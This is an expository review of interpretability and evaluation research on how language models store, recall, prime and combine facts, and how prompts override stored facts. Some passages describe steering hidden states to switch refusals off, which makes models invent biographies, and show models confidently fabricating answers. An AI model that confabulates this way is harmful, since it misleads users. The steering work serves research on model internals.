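Models can sometimes recognise a fact that they fail to recall, perhaps partly because recognition is easier. To judge a statement, a model chooses between two answers. To produce one, it has to rank the right token above the rest of its vocabulary, often several times in a row. A weak association might be enough for the first task but not the second. Some of WikiProfile's recall failures may therefore involve facts that are only weakly stored, in which case further training on them could help as much as a better prompt.

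### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps with questions that require several steps, but it also helps models recall WikiProfile's facts, which need only one. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The researchers infer that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored, although unstored facts are probably also harder to work out from other knowledge.

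Thinking helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. For GPT-5, it raised recall of stored facts by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap in recall between the two from 9 points to 2. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

Thinking helped models trained to do it answer correctly more consistently. Luck wouldn't explain this. If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, at least one in eight would be more likely to be right, but the model wouldn't be right more consistently. Variety may be the main benefit for the larger Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step. They were more often right at least once, but less consistent.

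Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps, using models in which they could turn it on or off. They took 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no correct answer. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

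A high pass@k with a large k means that the model can reach the answer, even if it rarely does so on the first attempt. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models, on both sets of questions and at every k up to 100. In some cases the benefit was larger at high k, where thinking nearly doubled the score of Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. Thinking therefore does more than make an already likely answer the model's first choice.

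### Thinking with no content

Gekhman and colleagues then separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the model writes. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 0.457 to 0.554.

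To test whether thinking mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers left it on but included the phrase "Let me think" only once. The model did worse than with the longer filler, so the extra length does help. In one example, the model wrongly answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, after either its own thinking or the long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

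Each filler token gives the model another position at which to process the question. Because the filler is fixed in advance, it doesn't let information pass through more layers between the question and the answer, so the benefit must come from more processing in parallel. When the model writes out its reasoning, it can also do more steps in sequence, because each token it writes goes back through all the layers as new input.

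On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler generally improved results as the input grew to 2,048 tokens, but results then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler fully matched real thinking across the range of k, so some of the benefit of real thinking must come from its content.

### Recalling related facts first

The thinking text rarely contained step-by-step deductions. It more often contained lists of possible answers, plans for a search or related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

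To test this, they used another model to extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed any that repeated the question or linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the question and the remaining facts. As a control, they supplied a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length.

The model did considerably better with the facts than with the control text. On EntityQuestions, replacing the model's thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far less text. The lists could still mention the right answer in a different context, which might have helped, but when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the remaining facts still worked better than the control text.

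When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With thinking off, it also answered correctly if the prompt included the facts about the first nine kings, but it named the seventh king if the prompt included the control text instead.

WikiProfile's storage test works similarly, since the Wikipedia text surrounds the question with related information. Thinking may let a model supply some of that context itself.

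This could also explain why thinking does little for some facts. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models did not meaningfully change how often they gave the right share price, basketball score or winning lottery number. Few related facts lead to a particular lottery number. The benefit of thinking may also have levelled off, since the experiment compared different amounts of thinking and Gekhman and colleagues' filler results suggest that this can happen.

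### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can invent the facts it uses to prime itself. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check every extracted fact with web search, then compared thinking that contained only correct facts with thinking that contained at least one incorrect one.

| Questions | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one incorrect fact |
|---|---|---|
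| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Harder questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared thinking with and without invented facts on the same question, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted the success rate with an invented fact against the rate without one and fitted a line. If invented facts made no difference, the slope should be 1, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

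This is weaker evidence than it seems. Success rates based on as few as ten answers contain random error, which can flatten such a line even when there is no real effect. Even within a question, an invented fact may be a sign that retrieval has already gone wrong rather than the cause of the wrong answer. A direct test would be to insert false facts into the thinking and see how the answer changes.

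The facts a model recalls while thinking can still help in choosing between its answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, average accuracy was 27.9%. Keeping only answers whose thinking recalled some facts raised it to 30.2%, and also requiring all those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. These gains depend on checking the facts with a search tool, which could often find the answer directly.

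### Training a model to recall better

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that meet a goal, such as correct final answers. Companies have used it mostly to improve thinking on mathematics and programming. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used it on factual questions instead. They let GPT-OSS-20B think before answering trivia questions from TriviaQA, and based the reward almost entirely on the final answer.

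Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, from 30.7% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning on the original model's successful thinking gave a smaller improvement, to 63.8% and 31.5%. On the harder SimpleQA questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

After training, the model's thinking didn't look much better to a human reader. It grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the model often just reached the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt point out that the text most useful for retrieving a fact need not look like good reasoning.

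Some of this gain may not depend on thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer immediately. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. As in Ma and Hewitt's experiment, accuracy on SimpleQA did not rise meaningfully.

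After this training, models often did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. The original models could usually reach the same answers when given 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made existing answers more probable. The training corrected about 52% of errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts, but only 6% to 13% where it had never appeared.

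## When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, the year in the prompt selected one of several stored answers. A prompt can also supply an answer that contradicts the stored one, and sometimes the model should accept it. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Argentina are football world champions, which stopped being true when Spain won the 2026 final. A prompt that reports the new result should override the stored fact, but a prompt that gives London as the capital of Poland normally should not. Most experiments use only false statements, and they differ in whether they count following the prompt as a success or a failure.

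### A false capital put to 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated and extended an experiment from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". "Warsaw" counts as the memorised answer and "London" as the in-context answer.

They made 47,299 such prompts by pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals. Another 1,928 covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages. The 31 models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and had up to 32 billion parameters.

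Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. Part of the reason is that small models hadn't stored some of the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the authors even without a false statement in the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had stored at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, so these two kinds of fact give a fairer test of the conflict. Their correlations with size were also the weakest, at 0.48 and 0.43, compared with 0.81 for authors. The trend was strongest in the Qwen3 base models, while larger Pythia models gave fewer memorised answers about headquarters.

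Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had opposite effects in different families. The table shows the change in memorised answers, in percentage points:

| Topic | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
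| All six topics | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The results behind these averages vary widely with model size. For authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised it by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. Every model received plain text without its usual chat format and had only ten tokens to answer, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

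### Frequent facts are harder to override

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's training text. When the prompt stated a false capital, the models gave the memorised capital more often if the country appeared often in that text. They also adopted the false capital less often if that city appeared often.

Fouilhé and colleagues used general word frequencies instead, because most of their models' training data is private. The frequency of the country's name had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-12B, memorised answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer at most 2.4% of the time in any group, so a trend would be hard to detect. But its base version gave the memorised answer 21% to 32% of the time and showed no upward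 trend either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that general word frequencies are a poor guide to these models' training data.

Gottesman and colleagues could count occurrences directly in their labelled Wikipedia text. They took facts that their largest model had answered correctly at some point in training and generated up to 50 false answers for each. Every false answer was of the right type and appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text. They then gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted "Rome" as a success.

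The model accepted the prompt's false answer most often when the subject had rarely appeared with the true answer. It also did so more often when the subject had rarely appeared with the false answer, but this effect was smaller. At the first checkpoint tested, the model accepted 58% to 78% of the false answers, depending on how often these pairs had appeared. After about one pass through the data, facts with frequent pairings had become hard to override. Facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training remained easier to override.

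These results suggest that the more firmly a model has stored a fact, the less likely a contradicting prompt is to override it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) also found that models resisted false statements about world capitals more than those about Olympic winners, where the models were less confident.

### The question and the text around it

The wording of the question can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five wordings after the same false statement. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format, 71% after "The capital of Poland is" and 95% after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but the difference here is 95. The results on size and frequency came only from the question-and-answer format, so another wording might change them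 too.

Adding text between the false statement and the question also changed the answers. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage had much less effect when placed before the false statement. In other model families, unrelated text often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

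### Heads that copy and heads that suppress

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that promote either the memorised city or the in-context one. They converted each head's output into scores for the two cities, much as the logit lens does for hidden states. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 15 consistently gave the memorised city a higher score. Multiplying that head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised ones from 43% to 4%.

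Shifting the model towards memorised answers was harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and the intervention didn't carry over to facts on other subjects, so the head was not a general switch between memory and prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, described a competition between copying from the prompt and recalling the stored fact. In prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads in late layers countered this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, not by raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied those heads' attention to the copied word by five, the model favoured the true answer in 50% of cases, up from 4%.

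*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but found several limits. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised it from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, whose product names, such as "Honda Aviator", often contain the answer. When they do, the model may be partly copying the true answer from the prompt.

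A head's role can also depend on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) ranked heads in Gemma-2B by their effect on one-sentence conflicts. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when a coherent passage supported the false claim. The paper also proves that one head in a simplified transformer can hold the associations for both copying and recall as terms in the same sum. The answer then depends on which terms are stronger.

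Changing several attention heads at once can backfire, because changing an early head alters the input to later ones. Li and colleagues address this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that have a consistent effect across types of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. In Gemma-2B, this raised the share of true answers from 11% to 75% after a single false sentence and from 0.2% to 73% after a coherent passage. Accuracy hardly changed when the prompt didn't conflict with a stored fact.

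### Shifting the balance with one vector

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a single vector instead of selected heads. They began with questions that a model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after a passage containing a false answer. They ran each question with and without the passage, saved the hidden state at the last token, and averaged the states for each condition at every layer. They then chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer. The vector is the difference between the averages at that layer:

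v = (average state without the passage) − (average state with it)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the hidden state h at the last token of a new prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory and a negative α towards the prompt. On a standard set of questions with altered passages, a positive α raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and a negative α raised its share of in-context answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. A control vector made from a random split had almost no effect.

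The same vector transferred unevenly to other datasets. It raised the share of memorised answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set of false statements, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. When there was no conflict, steering the model towards memory cut its accuracy on questions it had answered perfectly to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Those answers already came from memory, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen recall.

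Much of the effect may come from whether the prompt contains any passage at all. On one dataset, a vector made with irrelevant passages raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 74.0%, while one made with conflicting passages raised it to 86.5%.

### A rumour and a certainty

Steering shows that a vector can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses that vector to choose between the prompt and its memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by changing how certain a false claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt 90% of the time when the grass was described as "definitely purple", but only 14% when the claim was described as an unverified rumour.

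The researchers used prompts with true claims to find the direction in the hidden state that separated authoritative from doubtful wording. They then took matched pairs of prompts with false claims and, at eight layers, swapped only the part of the hidden state along that direction between the two prompts in each pair. Unlike steering, this uses values that occur in the model's normal runs.

They report that the exchange closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while exchanging random directions had almost no effect. But their measure adds the effects of exchanging both ways, so closing the whole gap each way would score 200%. On average, an exchange one way closed about a third of the gap in Qwen. This is still good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it leaves most of the effect of the wording unexplained.

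The direction was also fairly specific to the task. For questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap on the same measure, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. This is compatible with the broader transfer that Lou and colleagues found, because adding a large vector can change a model's answers even in tasks where those answers normally depend on something else.

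### Which answer counts as right

Calling a claim a rumour gives the model a reason to doubt it, but calling it definite doesn't make it true. The purple grass is false in both prompts, and Shih and colleagues measure only which source the model follows. The other studies treat such answers differently:

| Study | What the prompt contains | Answer counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues; Fouilhé and colleagues | False statements | Neither; they measure both |
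| Ortu and colleagues | False statements after "Redefine:" | The prompt's |
| Gottesman and colleagues | False statements | The prompt's |
| Li and colleagues, memory tests | False statements and passages | The true one |
| Li and colleagues, prompt tests | Text treated as reliable | The prompt's |
| Lou and colleagues, conflict tests | Statements and passages with a false answer | Either, depending on the direction of steering |
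| Lou and colleagues, applied tests | Retrieved documents, past conversations or rules | The one that uses the prompt correctly |

Ortu and colleagues have a reason for their choice, since "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to accept the new statement. Gottesman and colleagues' prompts contain no such instruction. Their test shows both how easily a user could update an outdated fact and how easily a false premise could mislead the model.

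None of the conflict tests in the table includes both real updates and false claims about the same kind of fact. A model that always followed the prompt would pass Gottesman and colleagues' test and fail Li and colleagues' memory tests, and a model that always relied on memory would do the reverse. To measure whether a model can tell updates from false claims, a test would have to include both and give the model evidence to distinguish them, such as a date or a source.

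## Telling recall from a good guess

In the conflict experiments, "Warsaw" counted as the memorised answer because it was the true one. But a model can give a true answer without having stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might complete this with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. Many experiments that trace facts through a model treat every correct answer as recall, so some of their results may describe guessing.

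### Sorting answers by where they come from

Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method that uses three tests to collect examples of four kinds of completion. One test is whether the completion is the right type of answer, such as a place after "was born in". Another is whether the model is confident, which they judge by checking that the completion is among its top three for at least five wordings of the prompt.

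The remaining test checks whether a shortcut could explain the answer. The researchers check whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". If the subject is a person, they also ask the model in which country or city the name is common. Finally, they replace the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" to see whether the model can get the answer from the rest of the prompt.

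| Category | Prompt | GPT-2 XL's completion | How the researchers chose the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" | "other" | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | "Russia" (it was Berlin) | Obscure subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" | "Ukraine" | Invented subjects, with a confident answer that one shortcut explains |
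| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | "Singapore" | Better-known subjects, with a confident, correct answer that no shortcut explains |

Each model has its own stored facts and biases, so the researchers built separate collections for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The categories differ in more than how the model reached its answer. For example, every exact-recall answer is correct and concerns a real subject, while every heuristic answer concerns an invented one. This could partly explain other differences between the categories.

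### What causal tracing shows for each kind

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, who added noise to the subject and restored one hidden state at a time. They divided the effect of each state by the total probability that the noise had removed:

normalised effect = [P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)] / |P(answer) − P(answer | noise)|

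Suppose noise lowers an answer's probability from 60% to 10%, and restoring one state raises it to 35%. The normalised effect is 0.5, because restoring the state recovers half of the lost probability. The effect is also 0.5 if the three probabilities are 6%, 1% and 3.5%, so answers with high probabilities don't dominate the average.

Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues had located stored facts. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. No position stood out for heuristics. The two Llama models gave similar results.

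Attention knockout also separated the categories in GPT-2 XL. Stopping the final position from attending to the subject reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. For heuristics it made little difference on average, partly because the category combines different shortcuts. Answers suggested by the wording became more probable, and answers suggested by a name became slightly less probable. It is still unclear why the effect for names was so small, since a guess based on the sound of a name should depend on the subject.

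A small neural network identified the category from the tracing results about three quarters of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Recall and guessing therefore produce different tracing results in these models, though the network may also have used differences in the models' confidence.

### Results that pooled all correct answers

When Saynova and colleagues mixed roughly equal numbers of exact-recall, heuristic and guesswork prompts, the average again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, even though two of the three categories didn't show this peak by themselves. An average can therefore look like recall even if many of the answers in it are guesses.

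They also checked CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset, which Geva and colleagues used for attention knockout. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of its prompts correctly. A shortcut could explain 510 of these answers: the wording in 335 cases, the person's name in 155 and both in 20. Some prompts nearly give the answer away, such as one that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice". About 365 prompts, including some of the 510, concern subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact. Only about 478 answers looked like exact recall.

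Some of the 510 answers may still have been recalled. A model may have stored a Japanese writer's nationality and also be able to infer it from the name, and the test shows only that this shortcut was available. The test also misses some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL associated the invented name "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, but none of the checks detected this.

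The main conclusion of the earlier work still holds, since the role of the middle MLP layers is clearest in exact recall. Its finding about the relation needs more qualification. Geva and colleagues found that blocking words other than the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 45%. Saynova and colleagues measured a drop of 50% for guesswork and 15% to 45% for exact recall, so the earlier figure may average over both.

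### Guesses that look like knowledge

Confidence can't separate recall from a good heuristic, because PRISM requires high confidence for both. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this by training small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace, and otherwise a program chose the attribute at random. If ρ is 0.9, a model that has learned only the surname pattern should be about 90% confident of the birthplace of someone who wasn't in its training data, including in the one case in ten where it is wrong.

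The researchers tried to detect false answers from the models' probabilities, attention and hidden states, but every method became much less reliable as ρ increased. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers also worked less well, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. Zucchet and colleagues' models also made confident errors about strangers, but the biographies in that study contained no real pattern to follow.

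Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. They measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, the models gave their wrong answers higher confidence ratings and repeated them more consistently. In the two smaller open models, most detection methods did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the biographies, and it doesn't show that the models were guessing from names, because two entities can share articles for many reasons.

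### Recognising a name

A model could avoid some of these errors if it represented whether it knew anything about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a long list of directions dⱼ, using only a few at a time:

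x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

The number aⱼ measures how active direction j is, and it is zero for most directions. The vector b is fixed. Each direction is a candidate feature. The crosscoder used to study training works similarly.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each direction by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. To find a general signal, they chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. They reversed the subtraction to find a signal for unknown entities.

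The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These directions represent familiarity, a concept that applies to many names but contains no facts about any of them.

To test what the directions do, the researchers added them to the hidden states of the models' chat versions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors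 were large, around twice the size of the hidden state.

The directions also affected recall. Attention heads that extract attributes normally attended more to known names than to unknown ones, but adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. Recognition may therefore help control the last step of the three-step account.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

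Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When it continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known entities and known answers suppress them.

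Artificially activating the known-answer features made the model name a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. But these interventions had to be strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

The model can also fail to refuse when it recognises a name but hasn't stored the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the refusal, so the model guessed a plausible paper from Karpathy's field.

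Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma model, Gemma 2B, that tracks uncertainty about the answer. It was also active in sentences such as one saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its activity would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one in about 73% of such pairs. The model therefore had some information about when it was likely to be wrong but still answered.

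### Recognition without refusal in newer models

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3, on real and invented Polish people and cities. In the largest model of each family, a probe trained on hidden states ranked a real name above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Classifiers that used only the names' spelling reached at most 79%, so spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

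Only Gemma-4 used this information to refuse. Its 12-billion-parameter version refused in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities (44%) and 246 of 400 about invented ones (62%). The largest model in each of the other three families gave 1,600 answers and never refused. Gemma-4 refused in over half of its answers about real people but 3% of those about real cities, so its refusals depend on the topic as well as on familiarity.

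Steering still worked in Gemma-4-12B. Moving the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Moving them the same distance in random directions produced garbled text but no refusals. The experiment covered one model and one kind of entity, with 42 athletes in each group. It shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that it normally determines whether the model refuses.

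*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found a similar split between models when asking about people with different levels of renown.

In this 2026 study, some models often answered "unknown" about little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography. Newer models therefore also represent familiarity, but not all of them refuse by default.

### Names as a way into memory

A familiar name can also affect tasks that don't require stored facts. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "India exports rice" follows from "India exports tons of rice", and the same inference holds for any other country and food.

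The researchers first replaced the opening statements with unrelated ones about the same entities. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas". LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to label such an inference valid if they had separately labelled its conclusion true.

They then kept the valid inferences but changed the names. The table shows the percentage of valid inferences that each model accepted:

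| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as indices to memory. The original names lead the model to retrieve a stored statement, which it wrongly treats as evidence for the inference. With new names, it loses that help. Common names may lower performance more than rare ones because the model has stored more about them that conflicts with a new sentence such as "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". But memory may not explain everything, since PaLM did worst with placeholders, which have no stored facts to interfere.

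*DERELAB* (2026) tested seven newer models on reasoning problems that used either invented words or the names of real objects. Using real names made no consistent difference in two types of problem, but it helped all seven models in a third type, where properties pass down a branching hierarchy.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether memory explains why models can often still judge inferences after all the nouns are removed. They compared items whose opening text appeared in a public training corpus with items whose text didn't. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. Eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, did better on new items written in the style of an older benchmark than on new items without its telltale cues, such as negation words in contradictions. Memory can't explain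 this difference, because none of the models could have seen these items in training.

Neither study repeats McKenna and colleagues' comparison of rare and common names, so it remains unclear whether familiar names still distort inference in the same way in current models.

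## Joining two stored facts without writing out the steps

Some questions describe their subject instead of naming it, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" One way to answer is to recall that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and then that he was born in 1946. Each fact is called a hop in the chain, and Spielberg, the unnamed entity that joins them, is called the bridge.

A model that writes out its reasoning can name Spielberg and then use his name like any other in the text. To join the two facts in an immediate answer, it must identify Spielberg and retrieve his birth year in a single pass through its layers. It could also produce the right year without identifying him, using a shortcut such as a stored link between *Jaws* and 1946 or a guess at a likely birth year. Researchers have to rule out these shortcuts before they can count a correct answer as recombination.

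### Known facts that models fail to combine

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. It used 30 relations that have a single answer, such as director, father and birth year, and kept 200 chains of each length. To exclude shortcuts, it removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't next to each other, and chains in which an earlier name revealed a later one, as "University of Oxford" reveals "Oxford".

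They then asked each model about every fact separately, and used a chain only if the model answered all of these questions correctly. For comparison, they also ran a version with the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity in this version an invented name, so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and included 16 decoy chains with the same relations in the prompt. They turned thinking off for all of the tests.

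In the main results, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) all got 100% of two-hop chains right when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. From four hops onwards, none got more than 12% right from memory. Longer chains were also harder when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, by which point the other two models were at chance. At six hops, the models did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and memory. They got 36% to 71% right this way, compared with 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone.

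The best two-hop success rate was 64%. A four-hop chain has three joins, so if each join succeeded independently at that rate, the whole chain would succeed 26% of the time. The actual four-hop success rates were less than half that, so errors on single joins don't fully explain the decline.

The check on single facts is limited because asking about "the director of Jaws" is a different request from asking about Spielberg, and Jang and colleagues showed that even small changes to a request can prevent recall. Shortcuts could also have raised the scores for answering from memory, since two entities that Wikidata doesn't link may still appear together in ordinary text.

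The advantage of the prompt depends on the task. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following one named relation after another, because the path branches and the model has to exclude points it could also reach in one step.

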